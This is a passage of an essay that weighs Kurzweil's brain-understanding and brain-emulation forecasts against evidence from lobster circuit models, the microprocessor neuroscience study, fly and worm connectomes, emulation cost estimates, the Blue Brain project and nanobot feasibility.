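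Neuroscientists do not agree on the cause or purpose of the drift. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* reviews theories in which synapses keep changing after an animal has learned a task, perhaps because of random noise, because the network slowly settles into a more efficient solution, or because new memories overwrite old ones. Other researchers propose mechanisms that do not require synapses to change, or trace part of the drift to changes in how an animal samples what it perceives. As for purpose, *Memory engram stability and flexibility* reports suggestions that drift is a flaw the brain has to compensate for, that it helps the brain keep learning, and that it marks memories with the time they were formed.

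That review also describes evidence that some memories seem to depend on a stable group of neurons, and that in other cases the overall pattern across the population persists while the individual cells change. If only the population pattern matters, drift is less of an obstacle to reverse engineering, because a modeller can ignore which cells carry the pattern. But nobody knows how the rest of the brain reads a pattern whose components keep changing.

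### Twenty million versions of one circuit

Neuroscientists might hope to avoid these problems by starting with a small circuit whose job and wiring they know. One of the best understood is in the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of neurons that drives the muscles of a lobster's stomach. Part of the ganglion produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons fire bursts in a fixed order. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) asked how precisely the neurons and synapses must be set to produce that rhythm.

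They reduced the circuit to three model neurons and seven synapses. For each neuron they had five or six versions, which made 150 combinations, and they gave each synapse one of five or six strengths, from no effect to nearly the maximum possible effect. That made 135,000 sets of synaptic strengths:

150 × 135,000 = 20,250,000 circuits

The researchers simulated all the circuits, and about 20% produced bursts in the right order. The researchers then compared these with recordings from 99 lobsters, using 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. In 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total, all 15 features fell within the range recorded in the real animals.

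The successful circuits had little else in common. All 150 combinations of neurons appeared among them, and six of the seven synapses took every strength from zero to the maximum. The seventh, from the second group of neurons to the third, was weak in 99.9% of the successful circuits, as it is in real lobsters. Prinz and colleagues show two circuits with almost the same rhythm even though every setting they compare differs at least threefold.

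The results undermine the common neuroscience method of averaging measurements from many animals and treating the differences as noise. For example, a circuit might work only if the product of two strengths is 16. If one animal has strengths of 2 and 8 and another has 8 and 2, both circuits work. Averaging them gives strengths of 5 and 5, whose product is 25, so a circuit with the average strengths fails. Averaging could therefore produce a model that does not work even if every measurement is correct.

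*Models Wagging the Dog* questions whether a database of models can settle how much real circuits vary. The doubt is reasonable, because the models were simplified and had to work in only one condition. A real lobster's circuit has to keep working while chemicals alter its neurons, and Prinz and colleagues acknowledge that this could rule out many of their solutions. But the finding does not depend on their database. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes a separate set of model circuits with similar rhythms, in which seven of the 15 settings spanned more than 94% of their permitted range.

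This result weakens Kurzweil's case on the science, because recording what a circuit does is not enough to reveal how it does it, even with three neurons. It helps his case on the engineering, because a builder who wants only the rhythm has hundreds of thousands of ways to get it. The settings still have to balance one another, since about 98% of the simulated circuits failed to match the real animals. Allen and Greaves took the variation between circuits as a sign that each one has its own precise design, but in the lobster, much of the variation may just reflect different ways of getting the same rhythm.

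### Neuroscience applied to a microchip

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested Linden's distinction between data and insight more directly. They took a machine that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor, and studied it as if it were a brain. The Apple I used this chip, and the Atari game console used a nearly identical version. Hobbyists had dissolved the chip's casing in acid, photographed the silicon and worked out how its 3,510 main transistors connect. They then used this map to build a simulator accurate enough to run old video games.

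Jonas and Kording had as much access to the chip as a neuroscientist could want. They had a complete wiring diagram, could record every transistor at once without noise, and could destroy any one transistor and then start again with an intact chip. They treated a transistor switching on as a neuron firing, and three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three behaviours. They then applied the standard methods of neuroscience and compared the results with what engineers know about the chip.

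| Method | What it found | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several types of transistor | The chip has one physical type |
| Disabling one transistor at a time | 186 transistors that only one game needs | Transistors do simple jobs such as adding, and none belongs to a game |
| Comparing activity with the picture on screen | A few transistors strongly tuned to the brightness of the latest pixel | Those transistors have no direct connection with brightness |
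| Averaging activity over regions | Rhythms that resemble brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past predicts another's future | The registers influence the accumulator, but in Pitfall not the reverse | The influence runs both ways |
| Reducing all activity to six patterns | Patterns that follow the clock and the signal for reading and writing memory | Both signals are real, but they say little about how the chip processes information |

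The methods found real structure, and some of the results were true, but no method came close to revealing the hierarchical organization that any student of electrical engineering learns. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and has its arithmetic unit carry it out on numbers held in the registers. Small circuits such as adders do this work, and each adder consists of a few logic gates. In a brain study, researchers might well have interpreted the 186 transistors as a centre for Donkey Kong.

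Jonas and Kording's result is strong evidence against Kurzweil's assumption that models follow soon after data. They had unlimited data from a system far smaller than a mouse's brain, but the data did not give them the missing insight. They might not have known that anything was missing if they hadn't had the engineers' account for comparison.

Jonas and Kording are careful about generalizing from the chip to the brain, since a transistor has three terminals, while a neuron may have thousands of inputs, and brain regions may be more specialized than parts of a chip. Their experiment was also more likely to fail than a real research programme. They recorded only the start-up of each game, so they never saw the chip do one thing at a time. A neuroscientist would try to design a task that isolates a single function, and Jonas and Kording think their results would have been far more informative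 if they had made the chip repeat one sum. They also think a better theory would have helped, since someone who suspected that the chip contained adders could have looked for them. They conclude that neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor, but not with current approaches.

### Measuring understanding

None of these studies can show that insight grows linearly, because nobody has a unit for it. AI Impacts makes this criticism of Allen, arguing that without comparable measures of progress, readers cannot tell whether slow progress and a long way to go mean that scientists will miss a particular date. It finds the same fault with Kurzweil, who says that software will develop fast but never measures its progress in years.

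Whether understanding of the brain appears to be slowing, growing steadily or accelerating depends on how it is measured. Suppose that neuroscientists could predict half of the variation in a brain region's activity, and that every five years they halved the part they could not predict. The share they could predict would rise from 50% to 75% to 87.5%, which looks like the slowdown Koch describes. The number of halvings would grow linearly, as Linden says. The accuracy of their models, measured as one divided by the remaining error, would double every five years, and Kurzweil could plot it as an exponential. Forecasting a date for the singularity requires knowing how much understanding is enough and how much scientists already have, and neither side has established that.

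Jonas and Kording suggest some tests of understanding that do not require a unit of measurement. The biologist Yuri Lazebnik proposed that people understand a system when they can repair it. A stricter test is to replace part of a brain with an artificial component that does the same job, as some engineers are trying to do for sensory and memory systems. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels, all of which a full understanding would cover: the problem the system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. By any of these standards, neuroscientists understand some sensory and motor circuits fairly well but hardly understand the regions that handle abstract thought. The date by which Kurzweil predicted a detailed understanding of every region has passed, which is better evidence for Linden's side than any of Linden's examples.

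Predicting brain activity is easier to score than understanding it, and AI has quickly improved the predictions. In 2025, Eric Wang, Andreas Tolias and their colleagues published a model in *Nature* trained on recordings from the visual cortex of mice watching videos. With a little extra data from a new mouse, it could predict how that mouse's neurons would respond, even to kinds of images absent from the original training. It could also predict some facts about the neurons' anatomy, which nobody had trained it to do. In the same year, researchers at Google and their partners released a public test in which programs forecast the activity of about 70,000 neurons in the brain of a young zebrafish. If scientists keep reporting scores on tests like this, they will finally be able to plot progress over time and debate the trend.

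AI also helps with the problem that Prinz and colleagues found. Researchers can train a network to infer which settings fit a recording, instead of simulating millions of circuits and discarding most of them. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* applies this method to a model of the same circuit in a crab, which has 31 settings, too many to search exhaustively. The network returns the whole range of settings that fit, not just one. Researchers can therefore see how a change in one setting can make up for a change in another, which is closer to an explanation than a prediction is.

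Researchers could build a model that predicts neural activity perfectly and still not understand the brain. Jonas and Kording's simulator reproduced the behaviour of every transistor in the chip, but this did not explain how the chip worked. They also point out that artificial neural networks are hard to understand even though researchers can inspect every part of them. A network that predicts neural activity may therefore be another system that nobody understands.

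A model is much easier to experiment on than a brain, however. A researcher can show a model millions of images overnight, find the few that would best distinguish between two theories, and test only those in living mice. This removes some of the slow laboratory work that Linden and Allen both describe, and it might make insight grow faster than it did when they wrote. The animal experiments still take weeks, and so far the best models cover the senses, where scientists can control the input exactly. They do not yet know what input they would use in place of images to study a region that plans or reasons.

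## Copying a brain without understanding it

Linden, Allen and Greaves all base their arguments on how slowly understanding of the brain grows. Those arguments are much weaker if engineers can copy a brain that nobody understands. The transhumanist writer Lincoln Cannon made this reply to them in *The Singularity Doesn't Require Understanding* (2011). He accepted Linden's view that insight into the brain grows linearly, but argued that it might be enough to scan a brain in sufficient detail and reproduce the details in a computer, along with a virtual or robotic body. People can ride a bicycle without understanding its physics, and a copied stretch of DNA works like the original even if nobody knows why.

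Three months later, Cannon (2011) gave Allen much the same answer in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*. He predicted that if scanners keep improving exponentially, people will be able to simulate human brains sometime this century, unless experts have underestimated the detail needed by many orders of magnitude.

Cannon agreed with Allen and Greaves that scanning the brain's structure is not enough, because a model must also include function. But he saw no reason why scanners should capture only structure. He cited functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. This was a poor example because each point in such a scan averages over many thousands of neurons.

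Cannon's DNA example leaves out the living cell, which already has the machinery to read a copied genome. A copied wiring diagram has no such machinery to run it, so a programmer has to write the rules for how the simulated neurons and synapses behave. The hobbyists who rebuilt the 6502 processor from photographs did not need to know what each circuit was for, but they did know how a transistor works. Cannon is therefore right that someone could copy a brain without a theory of the whole, but they would still need a theory of its parts, as Allen and Greaves argue.

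### The steps of an emulation

A whole-brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, wrote the first thorough plan for making one. They thought engineers would need a database of low-level facts about the brain and the rules for how each part changes from moment to moment. They assumed that a correct simulation at some intermediate level of detail, perhaps that of neurons and synapses, would automatically reproduce everything at higher levels. They also assumed that people can understand the components at that level well enough to simulate them, which Allen and Greaves doubt.

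In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) review the field seventeen years after Sandberg and Bostrom. They keep the earlier distinction between a simulation, which only has to match a system's outputs, and an emulation, which must also reproduce the internal causes of those outputs. Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it would probably invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

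Technicians first preserve the brain with chemicals that fix its cells in place, so the animal has to die. This step already works fairly well. In 2018 the Brain Preservation Foundation awarded a prize for preserving a whole pig brain well enough for an electron microscope to show its synapses. A machine then cuts the tissue into slices a few tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and an electron microscope photographs each one. This works well for small brains but is slow for those of mammals. Expansion microscopy may be faster. Researchers embed the tissue in a gel and make it swell so that a light microscope can resolve its synapses, and they can also label particular proteins. In mouse cortex they have reached a resolution of about 20 nanometres.

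Software then traces each cell from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, which is called proofreading. Tracing has improved faster than any other step. In 2018, reconstructing one fruit-fly neuron took 11.2 hours of human work on average. For the complete fly brain of 2024, it took about 19 minutes per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the total cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the first worm to roughly $100 for recent work on young zebrafish.

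The next step is to assign properties to the traced cells and synapses, and the images help much less with this. A connectome made with an electron microscope shows which neurons connect and roughly how large each synapse is. It shows little about which chemical a synapse releases, which receptors receive it, or which ion channels sit in the cell's membrane, although these determine how strongly a synapse acts and how readily a neuron fires. Most such maps also miss many gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. They leave out neuromodulators and neuropeptides, chemicals that spread through the tissue and can change how a whole circuit behaves. Images of a dead brain also do not show how its synapses would have changed with experience.

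Modellers can fill these gaps by recording the living animal beforehand, borrowing measurements from similar cells, or adjusting the unknown values until the model behaves properly. The last method runs into the problem that Prinz and colleagues found in the lobster, where hundreds of thousands of different settings gave the same rhythm. Recordings are also incomplete, since no one has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The best results are about 80% for a young zebrafish and 50% for a worm, usually at rates too slow to detect single spikes.

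Running the model is now one of the easier steps. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse brain made of simplified neurons would need about 10¹⁴ operations per second and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. One recent AI chip is fast enough but has only 288 gigabytes of memory. With the same computation per neuron, a human brain would need between 3 × 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, and the largest supercomputers already exceed that. Groups have run simulations close to human scale, but they had no human connectome to use.

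Finally, researchers have to check the emulation. A good one should predict recordings that its makers held back, respond correctly when they silence a neuron, and produce the right behaviour when they connect it to a body. Researchers have no agreed standard for any of these tests, so a group can largely choose its own criteria for announcing an emulation.

### The worm

The roundworm *C. elegans* should be the easiest case, because it has only 302 neurons and is about a millimetre long. John White and colleagues published its wiring diagram in 1986, after 15 years of work. Their computer's 64 kilobytes of memory were too little for the task, so they traced the neurons by hand on printed photographs with coloured pens. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions between nerve and muscle, and 600 gap junctions. Their map was a composite of several worms, but other groups have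 since mapped about ten individual worms.

Forty years after White's map, nobody has faithfully emulated the worm. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, built a simulated nervous system and body that can crawl. In the version Zanichelli and colleagues describe, the neurons send signals to the body but receive none from it, so the simulated worm cannot use its senses to steer. BAAIWorm, a Chinese model from 2024, adds this feedback. It includes 136 of the worm's neurons, each modeled in fine detail with up to 14 types of ion channel, and a body with 96 muscles. It can follow a chemical trail in a realistic zigzag. But its makers had direct electrical measurements for only five representative neurons, and they adjusted the strengths of the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings.

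Simeon and colleagues tried a method that needs no wiring diagram. They trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict what the worms' neurons would do next. The predictions stayed accurate for roughly 20 seconds. To extend them to about two minutes, the researchers would need some 30 times as much data, or more than 8,000 worms.

An experiment by Randi and colleagues in 2023 helps explain why the wiring diagram has been of so little use. They switched on individual neurons in the worm's head with light and measured how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often travelled differently from predictions based on the anatomy, partly because neurons also influence each other through chemicals released outside synapses. These chemicals include neuropeptides, of which the worm has more than 300, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation that includes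 them.

This is good evidence for Allen and Greaves, although the worm may be unusually hard to copy. Many of its neurons send smoothly varying signals instead of spikes, and it depends heavily on neuropeptides. Its body also bends, which makes the neurons hard to follow under a microscope. Lack of effort is also part of the explanation. Biologists have had the tools to stimulate and record most of the neurons in the worm's head at once for only the last few years, and no well-funded institute has taken on the whole job. But the worm rules out a simple form of Cannon's argument, in which getting the wiring diagram is most of the work of copying a brain.

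### The fruit fly

The adult fruit fly has given better results than the roundworm *C. elegans*, even though the fly's brain has over 400 times as many neurons. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a complete connectome of a female fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Correcting it by hand took about 33 person-years.

Philip Shiu and colleagues turned this map into a very crude working model. All the neurons followed the same rule, adding up their inputs, letting the total leak away over time, and firing when it passed a threshold. To decide whether each neuron excites or inhibits its targets, the team used a program that identifies the chemical at a synapse from how the synapse looks in the images. They based the strength of each connection on the number of synapses between the two neurons. The only free parameter was the effect of a single synapse, which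 had the same value across the whole brain. They set it so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts reached about 80% of its maximum firing rate.

The model had no gap junctions, learning or spontaneous activity, and it treated dopamine as an ordinary excitatory signal. Shiu and colleagues tested it by activating or silencing neurons in the model and checking whether the same neurons mattered in real flies, mostly for feeding and cleaning the antennae. Of 164 predictions, 91% were correct, including a new one about a group of taste neurons that suppress feeding.

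The model is a strong example for Cannon. The researchers tuned one number in one pathway and took most of the rest from the wiring, without first working out how each circuit operates. However, the tests were fairly lenient. They concerned which neurons respond and which behaviours those neurons trigger, in two circuits where signals take a rather direct route from the senses to the muscles. The model could not represent the difference between how a hungry fly and a full one react to the same drop of sugar.

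Lappalainen and colleagues got further with vision by training their model on a task. They modelled about 45,000 neurons of the fly's visual system, took the connections from partial maps, and trained the unknown properties so that the network could detect motion in film clips. Neurons in the trained model then responded much like the corresponding neurons in living flies, though the team had not trained them to do so. The method depended on having the correct wiring and knowing what this part of the brain is for, and for much of a human brain, nobody could name the task to train on.

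### A fly in a simulated body

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. Its video shows a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust from its antennae, and eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim that this was the first time a complete brain emulation had produced several behaviours in a body. Shiu, who is now Eon's head of engineering, also co-wrote the *State of Brain Emulation* report.

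The company's technical account is much more modest. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a system that combines Shiu's brain model, Lappalainen's visual model and an existing simulated body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program turns events in the virtual world into activity in the sensory neurons, updates the brain model, reads its output neurons and moves the body. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from the brain, but the program reads only a handful. The team chose by hand how strongly each of these affects the body. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, turn the commands into steps. The visual input is "somewhat 'decorative'" because it hardly affects what the simulated fly does.

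The virtual fly walks like a fly mainly because its engineers trained the leg controllers to do that. Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, illustrated the point with what her team called a digital sphinx. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that the team connected a simulation of a worm's nervous system to a fly's body and trained a network to translate between the two, and the fly walked. Srinivas Turaga, who leads a research group at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's Janelia campus, said that even a random network might do as well in Eon's setup, and that outsiders could not tell because the company had not published the details. Shiu largely agreed that the virtual fly was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

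The sphinx shows that lifelike movement is very weak evidence of a faithful copy. A simple control would be to shuffle the connections and see whether the fly still behaves normally. The sphinx does not undermine Shiu's earlier results, because he and his colleagues tested those against living animals and used no trained legs.

Eon's fly also lacks the ventral nerve cord, roughly the insect's spinal cord, which has tens of thousands of neurons. *Nature* published a map of a fly's entire central nervous system in June 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, the map suggests that local circuits spread through the body share much of the control of behaviour. If so, a scan of the brain alone leaves out part of what an emulation needs, even for walking.

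### A cubic millimetre of mouse

In mammals, researchers have so far mapped only samples of the brain. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published the wiring of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, about 0.2% of its brain. Software found roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses in it, and people have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons. The sample has nearly as many neurons as the fly's whole brain and ten times as many synapses.

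The project's greatest advantage is that the team recorded the activity of tens of thousands of the neurons it later mapped, while the mouse was alive and watching videos. Data that link structure to activity in one animal are rare, and modellers need them to learn how a neuron's shape and connections relate to its behaviour. A similar dataset is coming for the young zebrafish whose recordings Google and its partners released as a public test. That fish has about 100,000 neurons, and its connectome would let researchers compare wiring and activity across almost a whole vertebrate brain. In the first results, training on recordings from two other fish did not improve the predictions for this one, which suggests that individual differences will matter.

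The largest human sample, from the temporal cortex, is also about a cubic millimetre. It contains about 16,000 neurons, and people had fully proofread 104 of them when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote. The human brain is about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so the sample is about a millionth of it.

### What a human connectome would take

The amount of data follows directly from the volume. At a resolution of 10 nanometres in each direction, a millimetre is 100,000 points long. With two bytes for each point:

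1 mm³ = 100,000³ = 10¹⁵ points, or 2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

1.2 million mm³ × 2 × 10¹⁵ bytes = 2.4 × 10²¹ bytes

That is 2.4 zettabytes, or 2.4 billion terabytes. The best compression methods shrink such images up to 128-fold, which would still leave about 19 million terabytes.

| Animal | Neurons | Volume | Raw image data | State of the wiring map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 302 | 0.002–0.006 mm³ (whole body) | 4–12 terabytes | Complete for several animals |
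| Young zebrafish | 100,000 | 0.08 mm³ | 160 terabytes | Whole brain imaged, proofreading unfinished in 2025 |
| Adult fruit fly | 140,000 | 0.04 mm³ | 80 terabytes | Complete |
| Mouse | 70 million | 420–460 mm³ | About 1 million terabytes | 0.2% imaged, little of it proofread |
| Human | 86 billion | 1.2 million mm³ | About 2.4 billion terabytes | A millionth imaged, 104 neurons proofread |

The best starting point for estimating the cost is a 2023 study of the mouse brain by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, reports the study's estimates of $200 million to $300 million for imaging, with 20 electron microscopes running for about five years, and another $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading. Proofreading would therefore cost $100 to $300 per neuron. At the same price, proofreading the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would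 cost $9 trillion to $26 trillion. Imaging would cost about 2,700 times as much as for the mouse, or $500 billion to $800 billion, and finishing it in ten years would take about 27,000 microscopes.

These prices are already out of date. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the newest AI methods make far fewer errors and bring the cost of proofreading down to about that of imaging. On that assumption, a human connectome would cost between $1 trillion and $1.6 trillion. That price would have to fall about 400-fold, or halve eight or nine times, to match the Human Genome Project's budget of roughly $3 billion. This would take less than a decade if the price halved every year, as Kurzweil would expect. But the cost per neuron has halved only about every five and a half years since the worm connectome, and at that pace it would take nearly fifty years. Human tracing time has fallen at closer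 to Kurzweil's rate since 2018.

Recording a living brain is harder to scale up than imaging a preserved one. Microscopes can image a preserved brain over any length of time, but a living brain has to be recorded while it works, through tissue that scatters light, and without the equipment damaging it. The current record is about a million neurons in a mouse, or just over 1% of its brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a mammal will stay extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. Cannon had assumed that scanners would eventually capture function the way they capture structure, which now looks doubtful in mammals.

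Zanichelli and colleagues propose to get around the problem by mapping, recording and stimulating the same individual worms, fish and flies until researchers can work out how a neuron behaves from its shape, connections and molecules. Researchers would then apply those rules to mammals, where only the structure is available. They concede Allen and Greaves's point about the parts, but their plan would require much less knowledge than a theory of how brains think. A machine-learning program might even find the rules without anyone being able to state them. It is not yet known whether rules from a fly would hold in a human cortex.

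### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

The most expensive attempt to simulate a mammal's brain began in 2005, when the neuroscientist Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne with a supercomputer from IBM. In July 2009 he told a TED conference in Oxford that he could simulate the human brain within ten years, and that if he succeeded he would send a hologram to talk to the audience. *The Human Brain Project Hasn’t Lived Up to Its Promise* (2019) noted ten years after the talk that he had not succeeded.

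By then Markram had won funding for a much larger project and lost control of it. *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong* (Theil, 2015) reports that the European Commission chose his Human Brain Project in 2013 for an award of about $1.3 billion. In July 2014 an open letter attacked its science and management, and more than 800 people soon signed it. The project replaced its leadership in 2015 and put more of its effort into tools for other researchers. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* reports that the project ended in 2023, after spending about €600 million, without simulating a human brain.

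Markram worked from the bottom up, an approach that Nautilus' *The Big Problem with Big Science Ventures* describes as putting in as much detailed data as possible and watching what emerges. This resembles Cannon's proposal, except that Markram had no connectome to copy. His team measured samples of rat neurons, sorted them into types, and used a program to place and connect simulated cells according to statistical rules. Their main publication, in 2015, described a piece of rat cortex with about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. The simulated cortex was plausible but did not reproduce that of any individual rat, so it could not have contained a particular animal's memories, however well it ran.

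Markram's work also lacked a test it could fail. He once accused a rival at IBM of fakery for advertising a huge simulation of overly simple neurons. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* made a similar charge against Markram, arguing that anyone can solve a great many equations and call the result a brain, and that he had not explained how to tell whether his own simulation was any better. Shiu's fly model is far cruder than Markram's cortex, but it made 164 predictions that could have been wrong.

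Both projects had useful results. The Human Brain Project produced over 3,000 publications and more than 160 digital tools, according to Technology Networks' *Human Brain Project Reaches a Successful Conclusion*. EBRAINS's *Independent expert report* says that a panel of outside experts assessed the project for the European Commission and reached a strongly positive verdict, though EBRAINS is a research platform that the project itself created. Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024. Its staff explain in Blue Brain Project's *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* that the mission was to overcome most of the obstacles to building model mouse brains semi-automatically from what scientists know and can infer, a goal far short of a hologram of a human mind.

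The episode shows how badly even a neuroscientist can misjudge these timetables. Markram had spent his career recording from neurons, yet he promised a simulated human brain sooner than Kurzweil did.

### Kurzweil's maps

Kurzweil expected complete maps of the human brain in the 2020s, as part of his forecast that scientists would understand all its regions by about 2025. With three years of the decade left, existing whole-brain atlases, made with magnetic resonance scanners, are far too coarse to show single neurons. At the level of neurons and synapses, researchers have imaged about a millionth of one brain and checked a tiny part of that.

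Even at the growth rate Kurzweil assumes, brain mapping would not have met this date. Going from one cubic millimetre to 1.2 million takes about 20 doublings. If the largest mapped volume doubled every year from 2024, when the human sample appeared in print, the first complete map of a human brain would arrive around 2044. The next targets are about 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain, or two or three per cent of the whole.

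He could answer that he never needed every synapse. He planned to extract the principles of each brain region and write efficient programs that use them, and a few good samples might be enough for that. But extracting those principles requires understanding the brain, so Linden's objection applies. Copying avoids the objection only if the copy is nearly complete.

Scientists who work on emulation expect it to take longer than Kurzweil does, but few of them call it impossible. Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation "likely a few decades away". Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on the problem, so more money could shorten the wait. AI is already speeding up the tracing of neurons. It is much harder to predict when scientists will be able to work out what neurons do from how they look, because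 nobody has yet managed it for all 302 neurons of a worm.

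## Nanobots and other ways of enhancing the brain

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil argued that the most practical way to capture every important detail of the brain was to scan a living one from the inside, using robots no larger than blood cells. He never regarded slicing up dead brains as the best way to learn how brains work. The same robots would later connect the brain to computers. His forecasts that scientists will understand the brain and that people will merge with machines therefore both depend partly on nanobots.

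### Billions of robots in the blood

In Kurzweil's proposal, people would be injected with nanobots or swallow them. Billions of these robots would travel through every capillary in the brain, examine the nearby neurons and synapses, and send what they find over a wireless network to one another and to computers outside.

Kurzweil expected nanobots to produce virtual reality from positions near the nerve connections that bring in signals from the senses. They would do nothing until the user wanted a virtual world, then block the real signals and substitute artificial ones. They would also intercept commands to the muscles so that virtual limbs moved instead of real ones. Kurzweil also expected the robots to create and break connections between neurons and to add large artificial networks, which would expand human memory a trillionfold. He pointed out that a surgeon can place an implant in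 only a few spots, whereas nanobots could occupy billions of positions and leave on command.

Kurzweil thought the main remaining obstacles were size and cost, and expected engineers to overcome them by about 2030. In a later interview quoted by Linden, he promised full virtual reality from nanobots by the late 2020s. In Fortune's *Can we reverse engineer the brain* (January 2013), he gave the 2030s as the date for linking brains to the cloud. His book *The Singularity is Nearer* still gives that date.

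The predicted date is only a few years later than it was in 2001, but the predicted robots have changed a great deal. In 2001 and 2013, they were to be the size of blood cells. Miles's *In The 2030s, Nanobots In Our Brains Will Make Us ‘Godlike’* describes them as robots made from strands of DNA. In a 2024 interview quoted in PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045*, they were to be the size of molecules. A blood cell is over a thousand times as wide as a typical protein molecule. A robot as small as a protein would have no room for a computer or a radio, since even a single transistor on an advanced chip is larger.

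### Moving through the brain

Linden based his criticism on a robot seven micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) wide, about half the width of a typical neuron's cell body. He assumed that it would have to move through brain tissue, where the gaps between neurons and glia are roughly 20 to 60 nanometres wide, so the robot is between 100 and 350 times too wide to fit. Linden compared it to a Volkswagen Beetle crossing a car park full of large SUVs half an inch apart. The gaps also contain a mesh of proteins and sugars that carries signals between cells. He wrote that even a robot with a jet engine and a cutting laser would leave a trail of destruction.

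Linden also used the old estimate of ten glia per neuron, but the ratio is now thought to be about one to one. This hardly affects his argument, because the cells are packed just as tightly whatever their type.

Linden's criticism, however, applies to robots that leave the capillaries, which Kurzweil's often do not need to do. In the 2001 essay, they scan the brain from inside the capillaries and stay there while they produce virtual reality. That avoids the destruction Linden describes, but it raises the question of whether the robots would fit.

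Human brain capillaries are mostly between five and ten micrometres wide. A red blood cell is seven or eight micrometres wide, but it gets through by folding, which a rigid robot cannot do. A rigid seven-micrometre sphere would get stuck in many capillaries, and if injected into a vein, it would reach the narrow capillaries of the lungs before the brain. For lung scans, doctors inject a few hundred thousand slightly larger protein particles, which lodge in the lungs and later break down. Kurzweil's plan calls for thousands of times as many particles, and they would not break down.

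The total volume of the robots is surprisingly small:

one robot: π/6 × (7 µm)³ ≈ 180 µm³

a billion robots: 1.8 × 10¹¹ µm³ = 0.18 cm³

A billion robots would have a total volume of about four drops of water. The brain's capillaries hold about 20 cubic centimetres of blood, so the robots would fill only about 1% of the space. But a single robot can block a capillary. The brain has roughly 600 kilometres of capillaries, and if the average distance between branching points is 60 micrometres, they form about ten billion segments. A billion stuck robots could block a tenth of them.

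Experiments on mice suggest that this would be harmful. In 2019, Jean Cruz Hernández and colleagues reported that white blood cells were blocking about 2% of the brain capillaries in mice with a form of Alzheimer's disease. When the researchers cleared many of the blockages, blood flow rose substantially and the mice did better on memory tests.

Kurzweil could avoid this problem by proposing robots smaller than a blood cell, which his 2001 essay allows for. A two-micrometre sphere would pass through easily, but it would have only about a fortieth of the volume for its sensors, computer and power supply. A soft robot that folds like a red blood cell could be larger.

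### What a robot could detect from a capillary

Most neurons in the brain are within about 20 micrometres of a capillary, and an ordinary electrode can pick up spikes from at least twice that distance. The vessel wall doesn't completely block the spikes, and in 2023 Anqi Zhang, Charles Lieber and colleagues recorded them from individual neurons by threading flexible probes into blood vessels less than a tenth of a millimetre wide in rats' brains. Kurzweil's idea of recording neurons from inside the blood vessels is therefore sound, at least for a probe with a wire attached.

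Scanning synapses from a capillary would be harder. The cortex has up to about one synapse per cubic micrometre, so a sphere with a radius of 20 micrometres can contain around 30,000 of them. Kurzweil wanted the robots to record the strength and chemistry of each connection, but the sensor he described in his account of virtual reality could not do that. This transistor, developed at a Max Planck Institute, could detect and trigger a nearby neuron's firing without direct contact. The cell lay on the chip, with a gap of about a tenth of a micrometre or less. A robot in a capillary would be up to 200 times as far away, with other cells in between, and would have to tell tens of thousands of synapses apart.

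Virtual reality would require less detail. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres and each auditory nerve about 30,000, so a few million well-placed devices might replace sight and hearing. People can also use a very crude signal. A cochlear implant stimulates the auditory nerve through at most about two dozen electrodes, yet many deaf people can follow speech with one, because the brain learns to interpret the signal. Vinge had predicted that the brain would adapt to a poor connection in this way.

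### Power, signals and the immune system

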